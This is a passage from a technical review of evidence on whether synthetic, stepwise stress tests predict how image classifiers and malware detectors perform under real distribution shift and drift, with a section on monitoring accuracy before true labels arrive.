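There is good evidence that stepwise tests can predict whether performance will rise or fall, especially for X-rays. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips ones, and the counterfactual images predicted this. The simple alterations didn't, and a test that only damages images could hardly predict an improvement. The 96% for mammograms is less impressive, because performance generally fell on the new scanners, so always predicting a fall would have been about as accurate.

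The evidence is mixed on how well stepwise tests predict the size of the change. This table gives the average error in the predicted change, measured in average precision (a summary of PPV across levels of sensitivity) for X-rays and in AUC for mammograms. The last column shows the simple alteration that did best in each row, which makes simple alterations look slightly better than they are.

| Images and new scanner | Counterfactual images | Best simple alteration |
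|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| X-rays, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Counterfactual images estimated the loss clearly better than the simple alterations in two of the five rows. On the Senograph 2000D, they underestimated it almost as badly as the simple alterations, which had suggested hardly any loss.

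### Ranking models that face the same change

Most of the 0.93 correlation probably comes from the difference between the two scanner changes, so it may not show that counterfactual images can rank classifiers. The calculation combined the results for both changes. Performance rose on IDC and fell on Philips, so a test that got those two directions right would show a high correlation even if it couldn't distinguish one classifier from another.

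Kendall's tau can be used to check this. Nine classifiers were tested on each change of scanner, giving 18 results and 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, one classifier was moving to IDC and the other to Philips. If every classifier gained on IDC and lost on Philips, in both the real and the counterfactual tests, then all 81 pairs were in the right order. In the other 72 pairs, both classifiers were moving to the same scanner. If those pairs were split evenly between right and wrong, tau would be 81/153, or 0.53. The reported value is 0.49, so the predictions must have put only 33 of the 72 in the right order and 39 in the wrong one. For a hospital choosing among classifiers for one particular new scanner, the predictions are therefore no better than chance.

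The mismatch may be partly due to the real results, because only 121 of the 6,179 real Philips images in the test showed pneumonia, too few to rank similar classifiers reliably. The counterfactual images also ranked classifiers better on the other X-ray shifts. By the same calculation, they correctly ordered at least 68% of the pairs of classifiers facing the same change when the patients' sex changed, and at least about 63% when sex and scanner changed together.

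Stammel and colleagues' comparison has other limits:

- They ran each simple alteration at one strength. They point out that the best strength probably varies between models and datasets, so a full curve might have predicted more than a single point did.
- They had trained the classifiers with random colour changes and blur, which makes similar alterations in the test less harmful.
- The generator had learned from images taken on the target scanners, though not from the test patients or from any diagnoses. A hospital could collect such images from a scanner it already owns, but not from one that isn't on the market yet.
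- The 18 results aren't independent, because many share a design and a set of test images. The team therefore gives no p-values.

They also switched the scanner completely, with no steps in between. The study therefore supports using counterfactual images at the far end of a shift path, but it doesn't test the shape of a degradation curve.

### Synthetic and natural shifts in everyday photographs

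Larger comparisons come from everyday photographs, for which hundreds of trained models are available. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic shifts, such as noise and blur. Others were natural shifts, which use only unmodified photographs. One example is ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as the first.

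A model that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on shifted ones too, so a high score on shifted images may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy would get:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If typical models with the same ordinary accuracies score 68% and 79% on the shifted images, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −3. The second is still one point more accurate on the shifted images.

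By this measure, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur weren't much more robust to those natural shifts, so a corruption can help predict robustness even if training on it does little to improve it.

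A later study seems to contradict this result. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.857 between the standard ImageNet-C corruptions and ImageNetV2. The study used different models and also a different measure, the drop in accuracy without any adjustment for each model's initial accuracy. Its 21 models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on extra data, so some of the correlation may reflect general quality. The two results can both be right, because corruptions may help to separate strong models from weak ones but do much less to show which of two equally accurate models will perform better under a natural shift.

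Laugros and colleagues also studied which sets of corruptions predict best. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, according to whether training on one made a network more robust to another. Models' robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones, so a model's resistance to blur barely predicts its resistance to rotation.

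They then built thousands of test sets from these categories and compared results on them with results on five natural shifts. With six corruptions in each set, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. Correlations were higher for larger sets and lower for sets that drew unevenly from the categories. The best sets had three corruptions from every category and averaged 0.748, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C. ImageNetV2 was the only shift that ImageNet-C predicted better than the new sets did. For a medical tester, the practical advice is to add corruptions from new categories before adding more from a category already well covered.

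A corruption's name doesn't reliably show what it predicts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how models that label every part of a street scene perform in synthetic and real bad weather.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
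| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The figures for fog and night are too low to support the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from the overall figure, that testers don't need to photograph real conditions. They too used raw scores, which reward generally good models, and they tested only the middle of the five severity levels. Their results concern how models rank, and even a high correlation wouldn't show how much performance a model loses.

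### Accuracy on the line

If ordinary accuracy already predicts accuracy elsewhere, a stepwise test must predict it better to be worth running. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on data like its training data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after the team applied z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation it explains.

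| Ordinary data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with plain random noise | 0.44 |

On the first three shifts, a tester could rank the models by ordinary accuracy alone. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but the line means that models with the same ordinary accuracy lose about the same amount.

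Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and it also pushes the points in a random direction. If the classifier draws a straight boundary and there are many dimensions, then

z(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × z(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to about 88%, or from 85% to about 77%. The random push has little effect, because in many dimensions a random direction almost never lines up with the one the classifier relies on. Its effect is proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

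Plain noise didn't fit the pattern because it doesn't vary across an image the way real photographs do. Adding noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. Plain noise is one of the easiest shift paths to build, and testing with it evidently measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture, but this is useful only if the clinic's images have that kind of noise.

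The most worrying exception for medicine was Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after the team averaged ten training runs of each model. Heavily varying the training images reduced the spread but didn't remove it. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals is therefore almost useless for choosing between these models. A stepwise test would be most useful in cases like this, if it can distinguish the models in advance.

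### Measured effects of real scanners

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much a real change of scanner reduces performance. Using seven public datasets, they trained networks on images from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers and tested them on images from both that source and the other. They repeated each experiment ten times. On average, AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that CT was least affected because its settings are more standardised.

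The averages hide a lot of variation. These are some of the individual results.

| Task | Trained on | AUC, same source | AUC, other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Other makers | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Manufacturer 5 | 0.917 | 0.801 |
| Throat cancer virus status, CT | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.738 |

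The first row accounts for most of the MRI average. Without it, the average fall for MRI would be 0.034, close to the figure for CT. The X-ray average comes from a single dataset. The ordering of the three kinds of scan is therefore only a reasonable guess. The different scanners also imaged different patients, so differences between patients may explain part of each change.

The direction of the move has a clearer effect. Going from Siemens to other makers destroyed the prostate network's performance, while the reverse move reduced it only slightly. A degradation curve from scanner A to scanner B therefore shouldn't stand in for one from B to A. Guo and colleagues also found that adding simple noise to the training images didn't help on other scanners, which fits Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic changes often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

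All these figures are AUCs, so they don't measure threshold drift. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, studied networks that recognise dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. They trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of four large, accurate ones, then tested them on images from a scanner that was not used to train any of the networks. This training raised the AUC of one small design from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. But its F1 score at a fixed threshold changed by between −0.007 and +0.013, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

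Much of the loss came from the threshold. On one scanner, a small network labelled 21% of the cells positive, but 35% were. The team adjusted the small network's scores by a single number, estimated from a large network's predictions on unlabelled images, and this raised its average F1 across scanners from 0.725 to 0.762. That was as good as choosing the threshold with the new scanner's correct labels. A test that correctly ranks models by AUC may therefore rank them wrongly for a clinic that keeps its old threshold.

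### Edited X-rays and hidden shortcuts

Average performance on a new scanner doesn't show what a classifier has learned to rely on. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues looked for hidden weaknesses by using a diffusion model to repaint part of each chest X-ray. One mask marks the area to change and another marks the area to leave alone. Without the second mask, the diffusion model may remove a collapsed lung along with the tube that doctors inserted to treat it, because it has learned that the two usually appear together.

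Researchers suspected that a classifier might be using chest drains as a shortcut for identifying collapsed lungs. In one collection, only 1% of the X-rays showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the real test set had just 16 of them. The researchers created 628 more by editing the collapsed lung out of other images and keeping the drain. A classifier with 93.3% accuracy on the real test set was right on only 17.9% of the edited images, because it had largely learned to detect drains.

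A second experiment used a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different hospitals. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on similar test data. When the team removed the signs of disease but left features of the positive hospital's images, such as text markers, accuracy fell to 5.5%.

Bad editing could also cause such falls, so the team ran the same images through classifiers that had less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

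| Task | Classifier | Real test set | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Prone to the shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | Prone to the shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The comparison classifiers did far better on the edited images, which is strong evidence that the shortcuts caused most of the falls. Ordinary testing can miss this difference. On the real test set, the two classifiers' results for collapsed lung differed by less than half a point.

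The size of these falls doesn't predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose at a hospital, because all the edited images were negative cases built to expose one weakness. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a drain but no collapsed lung, even total failure on them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The loss would be much larger at a hospital that images many patients after treatment. Pérez-García and colleagues also warn that a fall on edited images may not reflect real-world performance, because the editing may be poor.

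### The adversarial end and ordinary shift

Whether adversarial tests predict performance under ordinary shift depends partly on why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes. One explanation is that they rely on nonrobust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny, deliberate change can reverse. If a scanner or a blurred lens disturbs the same patterns, classifiers that are vulnerable to adversarial changes should also be vulnerable to ordinary shift.

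Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, first checked that such patterns exist in medical images. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained network would mistake it for a randomly chosen other class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary images with wrong labels, because only the invisible pattern connected each image to its label. A new network trained on this set still classified 59% of unaltered bowel-tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the patterns carry real information about the tissue.

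The team then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn to ignore such patterns. The figures are balanced accuracy on unaltered images and on the MedMNIST-C corruptions.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Bowel tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
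| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training helped with corrupted images on all of the five datasets except pneumonia X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. For bowel tissue, the adversarially trained network is better overall only if more than about 37% of images are as badly corrupted as those in the benchmark. The threshold is about 24% for retinal scans, and few clinics would have that many badly corrupted images of either kind.

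The benefit may also be smaller for better networks. The ordinary networks here lost more than 55 points under corruption, while those Di Salvo and colleagues tested lost 7 to 20 points on average across their datasets. Mouton and colleagues used images only 32 pixels wide and a single network design with no earlier training on other images, which may have made the networks unusually fragile. They also note that they tested only artificial corruptions.

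The evidence is less encouraging for natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between models' robustness to adversarial attacks and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Adversarially trained models handled small changes between neighbouring video frames better than expected, by 6.7 points on average in one collection, but they started from a lower accuracy. On the hardest frames in that collection, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinarily trained ones.

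Miller and colleagues' mathematical model suggests why a classifier's performance under ordinary shift can differ from its performance under attack. In the model, a random change to the inputs hardly affects any particular classifier, so classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy degrade by similar amounts. An adversary who knows the classifier can change the inputs in the direction it relies on, and equally accurate classifiers can then perform very differently. A screening programme that expects only ordinary shift therefore has little reason to prefer a classifier for its score under attack.

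### The same patients and slides, scanned again

The most direct way to check a shift path is to image the same person or object under several real conditions. Only the conditions change, so the tester can compare each simulated step with a real one.

The scanner's effect is easiest to isolate with tissue slides, because rescanning a slide harms nobody. For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers scanned 48 slides on five scanners and aligned 480 regions, so each region has five images that differ only in the scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used rescanned slides to test large general-purpose models of tissue images. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, AUC stayed largely stable while the predicted probabilities shifted. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, but here differences between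 patients can't explain it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adds that, in such a study of identical slides, model size didn't reliably predict robustness.

Some models' results change little when the scanner changes. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded prostate cancer on slides from three scanners. Agreement between scanners on the main grade ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more. Most slides kept the same grade, and most of the rest moved by one step. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* reports that a test gave the same risk category in two laboratories with different scanners for 94.7% of patients. Such agreement doesn't establish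 accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake on every scanner.

Scanner type, however, is poorly suited to stepwise tests because scanners have no natural order. No existing machine produces an image halfway between a Philips and an IDC X-ray. Radiation dose is better suited because a hospital might use a half dose.

Scanning patients repeatedly exposes them to more radiation, so such studies are small. In *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS*, 40 patients had two chest CT scans in succession, the second at about an eighth of the dose. Detection software found 72.1% of the lung nodules on the first scan and 67.4% on the second (p = 0.50). These percentages are consistent with 43 nodules, of which the software missed two at the lower dose that it had found at the higher one, and found none at the lower dose that it had missed at the higher one.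 This sample is far too small to show whether the lower dose is safe.

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* reports how many liver lesions radiologists found on CT scans at three radiation doses, with software that reduces noise. Three doses give enough points to begin plotting a degradation curve.

| Dose | Lesions found |
|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% |
| Medium | 65.2% |
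| Low | 58.9% |

Most of the loss came in the first step, which a test of only the two ends would not have shown. False alarms hardly changed, at 21, 18 and 20. But these readers were people, and a classifier could degrade in a different pattern.

Phantoms allow many more steps. Yao, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of tube voltage, radiation dose and adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction*, scanned an artificial chest containing 12 artificial nodules five times at each of three very low doses, and ran detection software on the scans. Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, used six combinations of current and voltage. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* compares four detection programs at three doses. It shows one nodule that was clear at the two higher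 doses but that one program missed at the lowest.

Phantoms provide real scanner noise at every dose, but their nodules are regular spheres and their anatomy never varies. None of these dose studies compared a simulated curve with a real one. A tester could do this with a simple experiment that scans a phantom at five doses, simulates the lower four from the highest, and compares the classifier's sensitivity on the real and simulated scans at each dose. Erenstein and colleagues did the first part of this for chest X-rays when they used a phantom to set their simulated noise. Good agreement would support the noise simulation, but it would not show that the classifier performs well on patients.

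### The case for and against stepwise tests

The best argument for stepwise tests is that they can isolate the cause of a drop in performance. When performance falls at a real hospital, the scanner, the patients and the labels may all have changed, and Guo and colleagues couldn't fully separate their effects. When a test changes only the image's scanner style, or removes only the collapsed lung, the tester knows where to look. Stepwise tests can also create cases that are too rare to collect. The chest-drain classifier, for example, would have looked excellent in almost any ordinary test.

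The best argument against stepwise tests is that real shifts combine causes, and the combined effect needn't be the sum of the separate ones. The scanner update raised every woman's score by 0.36 standard deviations and increased false alarms from 498 to 995 per 10,000 women. If new image-processing software did the same by itself, a tester who studied the two changes separately would expect about 1,490 false alarms from both. There would be about 1,780, because the second rise pushes more healthy women over the threshold than the first did. If the software lowered the scores by the same amount instead, the two changes would cancel out, even though each looked harmful when tested alone.

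Testers can combine causes they know about, as Stammel and colleagues did with sex and scanner, and their predictions held up well. A change nobody thought to include is a harder problem, because a real clinic may then not match any step in the test. In Dünkel and colleagues' comparison, for example, accuracy was lower on real snow photographs than at any level of generated snow.

A hospital can sometimes tell, before it has any diagnoses, that its data differ from the test data in more than noise. It measures the noise in its own images, finds the matching severity on the test's curve, and compares the share of patients the classifier flags with the share it flagged at that severity in the test. If the classifier flagged 6% in the test but flags 11% at the hospital, something besides noise has changed, such as the contrast of the images or the number of sick patients. Matching shares don't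 rule out such changes, because two changes can push the share in opposite directions.

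## Comparing the test with drift after deployment

Matching a hospital's noise level to the test's curve checks the prediction at one moment. After that, scanners, patients and diseases keep changing, which researchers call drift. To check the curve against drift, the tester saves the curve, the method for measuring severity and the operating threshold before deployment. Each month, the hospital measures the severity of its new images and reads the expected sensitivity and specificity off the curve. When the true outcomes arrive, it calculates the actual sensitivity and specificity and compares them with the expected values.

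Suppose the curve predicted a sensitivity of 87% for one year's images, and the classifier found 78 of that year's 100 cancers. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a nine-point gap. Something other than the measured severity probably changed.

### Testing malware detectors in time order

Malware authors change their programs to escape detection, so drift is fast. Labels are also fairly easy to get, because antivirus companies usually agree within about a year on which apps were malicious.

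Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, trained detectors on the first year and tested them on each month of the next two. They set three rules for such tests:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

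Earlier studies usually split their apps at random. The table compares the two approaches using the F1 score, which is 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity). The last two rows come from an extended version of the study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), with 259,230 apps from five years.

| Detector | Apps from | F1, random split | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
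| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Random splits hide the decline because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family has 50 members, a random split almost certainly puts some of them in the training set, and the detector then recognises the rest. In real use, a new family has no members in the training data.

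Breaking the other rules also distorts the scores. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can succeed by learning which Android functions existed when each app was made. If malware is too common in the test set, PPV rises, which raises F1. One version of MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were, even with the dates in the right order.

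To summarise a detector's results over N test periods, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here f(k) is the score in period k, and the sum runs from the first period to the second-to-last. AUT is the average height of a degradation curve plotted against time instead of severity, so it also doesn't show when the score fell. Over 24 months, the AUT of F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a DeepDrebin-type neural network. Drebin did better than the network for the first few months and worse after that. In the five-year study, which used different data and fewer features, Drebin had a higher time-ordered score than the network. Despite those differences between the studies, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a ranking over two years will hold over four.

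### More than a decade of drift

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed drift for much longer, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as ordinary test data. The following results are for LightGBM, a decision-tree model.

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUC |
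|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | Under 2% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

Nearly all of the decline came from missed malware. About 37% of the apps were malicious, which breaks the third rule and inflates the early scores. With the same error rates and 10% malware, F1 would start near 0.88 and end near 0.49.

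The decline was also uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) offers a plausible explanation for such recoveries: malware families lose popularity over time, and an old type of behaviour can become common again.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 858,859 apps. It trained detectors on apps from 2013, using information about each app's code, its behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. With the best combination of these, LightGBM's F1 was 0.93 in 2014, fell to 0.40 in 2016–2017 and rose to 0.48 in 2018–2025. The number of years since training is therefore a poor measure of severity.

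Regular updates slowed the decline but did not stop it. One method retrained the detector every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps, using only information from the apps' code. The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.87 and then to 0.71 over the same three periods. With another adaptation method, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.21.

### Drift and crafted inputs

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition tests detectors for both decay over time and resistance to deliberate changes. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes an entry, explains the scoring. One track measures the share of malware a detector still catches, while flagging no more than 1% of harmless apps, when an attacker may change 0, 25, 50 or 100 of the features it reads. Another ranks detectors by AUT on four test sets from 2020 to 2022.

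In the test, the true worst-case detection rate can't rise as the attacker is allowed to change more features, whereas after deployment the detection rate can recover over time. The attacker also changes only malware, so the detector's specificity stays the same throughout the test. After deployment, harmless apps change too, so specificity can shift. A company therefore can't use a fall at 50 changed features to predict which year its detector will fail.

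Drift can make a detector easier to attack, though. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested detectors on apps from 2008 to 2020, with and without crafted changes. As the gap between training and testing grew, accuracy fell in both conditions, and retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss without removing it. The attacks changed lists of features instead of working apps, and the attacker practised on a simple stand-in model, so this is only moderate evidence about real attackers. *REPLICANT* (2026) limits its main attack tests to the year after training because drift would make the attacks look more successful. A robustness figure measured at launch may therefore be too optimistic a year later.

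### Planted threats in real bags

Antivirus companies can go back and label old apps, but an airport rarely learns what was in a bag that a screener cleared. Real bombs are also too rare to measure how often screeners miss them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals the inserted threat and records whether the screener caught it, so the airport can measure how often screeners miss inserted threats during ordinary work.

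The airport can also find out which threats screeners miss. The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues found that detection gets worse when a threat appears from an unusual angle, other objects overlap it, or the bag is cluttered. A gun lying flat is easy to recognise, but seen end-on it may look like a small block of metal. If the airport grades its planted images on these properties, it can plot detection against difficulty and compare the result with a laboratory test.

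Such a curve takes time to build. If one bag in 100 contains a planted threat and a screener sees 300 bags per shift, collecting 100 planted cases takes about 33 shifts. With a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If the cases are spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, it rises to 9 points at each level.

Planted threats also have two biases. The software can plant only threats from its library, so the results don't cover a smuggler's new hiding place. And planting makes threats more common, which may keep screeners more alert, as extra cancers did for radiologists.

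### Planted cases in medical screening

A frozen classifier's behaviour doesn't change when planted cases become more frequent, so a hospital could test it on any number of them. But it gives a stored image the same score every time, so replaying last year's cancers every month would reveal a software fault, not drift caused by a new scanner. To detect that drift, the hospital has to scan a phantom with known lesions on the current machine or insert tumours into copies of today's healthy mammograms.

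Inserting a tumour must leave no trace that the classifier could use. One check is to insert patches of healthy tissue in the same way and see whether the scores rise. The tumours must also be as hard to see as the cancers in the programme. A library made only from cancers that screening caught would leave out interval cancers, which are much harder to detect. The hospital must keep the altered copies out of the women's records so that nobody is recalled because of an inserted tumour.

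Even if all this holds, testing with inserted tumours measures only how well the classifier finds known kinds of cancer in current images, so it can't detect changes in the cancers themselves.

### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

With real patients, a hospital learns within weeks whether most of the women it recalled had cancer, so it can calculate PPV quickly. To calculate sensitivity, it must also wait for the cancers it missed to be diagnosed, so a fall in sensitivity could go unmeasured for years.

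A classifier's own confidence gives a faster estimate of its accuracy. If its probabilities are well calibrated and average 90% for the answers it chooses, about 90% of those answers should be right. One variation takes the accuracy on labelled data and subtracts any later fall in average confidence. Another sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy.

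All three estimates fail when the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose a new scanner makes some tumours look like ordinary tissue, and the classifier gives each of 100 such cancers a 2% probability of being malignant. Its average confidence in these cases is 98%, but it misclassifies all of them.

Disagreement between classifiers can give a warning without relying on any one classifier's confidence. Kamol and colleagues trained three malware detectors on different kinds of information about the same apps. The detectors' agreement fell from 0.768 in 2014 to below zero by 2024, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But classifiers can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they learned from the same data.

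### Matching each step to the last

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, avoid relying on confidence by passing labels forward in time. Their method, IUPM, starts with a set of labelled cases and then repeats these steps:

1. Match the new, unlabelled cases to those from the previous step. The program uses optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance between cases and can split a case among several partners.
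2. Give each new case a mixture of its partners' labels.
3. Estimate accuracy as the average chance that the classifier's answers agree with these inherited labels.
4. Measure the uncertainty of the estimate. If it is too high, ask a person to label the most uncertain cases.

For example, suppose the program matches a new mammogram 70% to one earlier image and 30% to another, and their inherited probabilities of cancer are 0.9 and 0.2. The new image's probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. If the classifier labels the image "cancer", the label has a 69% chance of being right.

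The uncertainty for a case with a chance p of being right is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 here. It is zero when all the inherited labels agree and largest when they split evenly. Because each step mixes the previous step's labels, uncertainty carries forward and tends to build up. Koebler and colleagues ask for labels when the average uncertainty exceeds 0.1, as it would if a little over a fifth of the cases were split evenly and the rest were certain. A person then labels the most uncertain half of the current cases, and later steps inherit those answers.

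The main experiments used points on a flat surface in three arrangements, called clusters, moons and circles. Over 100 steps, the clusters and moons rotated by 2° per step, and the inner circle slid sideways. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated accuracy of a small neural network.

| Method | Clusters | Moons | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 44.0 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
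| Confidence level set on labelled data | 43.5 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| Matching straight back to the first step | 46.7 | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| IUPM, no new labels | 30.4 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| IUPM, with new labels | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The confidence estimates failed because the classifier stayed confident as points moved into regions it misclassified. Direct matching failed on the rotated sets because, after a large rotation, a point's nearest match from the first step often belonged to another class. Small steps reduced this problem, but on the clusters IUPM was still wrong by 30 points until it received new labels.

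The method used labels at 10 to 15 of the 100 steps, covering 5% to 7.5% of all cases. When the team randomly chose which cases to label, the estimates were about as accurate but needed two to three times as many label requests.

The advantage was smaller on ordinary photographs. The team applied seven changes, including blur, contrast and rotation, in 20 steps. Without new labels, IUPM's average error was 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the best confidence method. That confidence method was better on rotated photographs, with an error of 5.6 points compared with IUPM's 10.2.

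Koebler and colleagues tested real drift using American yearbook portraits. They trained a network to classify gender from photographs taken between 1930 and 1934, then measured its accuracy on photographs from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy stayed almost flat until 1966, then fell sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. They point out that many men around 1980 had hairstyles like those of women around 1930. Only IUPM detected the fall, but it needed new labels to track the recovery.

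### Why IUPM needs small steps

Koebler and colleagues prove a limit on the error of IUPM without new labels:

error ≤ Σᵢ Lᵢ × εᵢ

Here εᵢ is how far the cases move at step i, and Lᵢ is how quickly the correct labels can change with distance. The limit grows with every step, and a single large move can make it useless. If a hospital replaces its scanner overnight, there are no intermediate images. The program might then match healthy women on the new scanner to women with cancer on the old one. If all their matches had cancer, the inherited labels would agree, and the measured uncertainty would be low even though the labels were wrong.

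The matching also can't detect a change in prevalence. Optimal transport has to use every earlier case equally, so the overall share of cancer labels stays fixed until somebody supplies new labels. If cancer became twice as common, the program would still use the old rate. The problem is worse when the disease is rare. The team used 200 cases per step for handwritten digits, but at a prevalence of 0.5%, 200 women would include only one with cancer.

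A person can label a digit or a portrait in seconds. A radiologist can give an opinion on a mammogram, but nobody can know that day whether an interval cancer will appear within two years.

### Finding out what has changed

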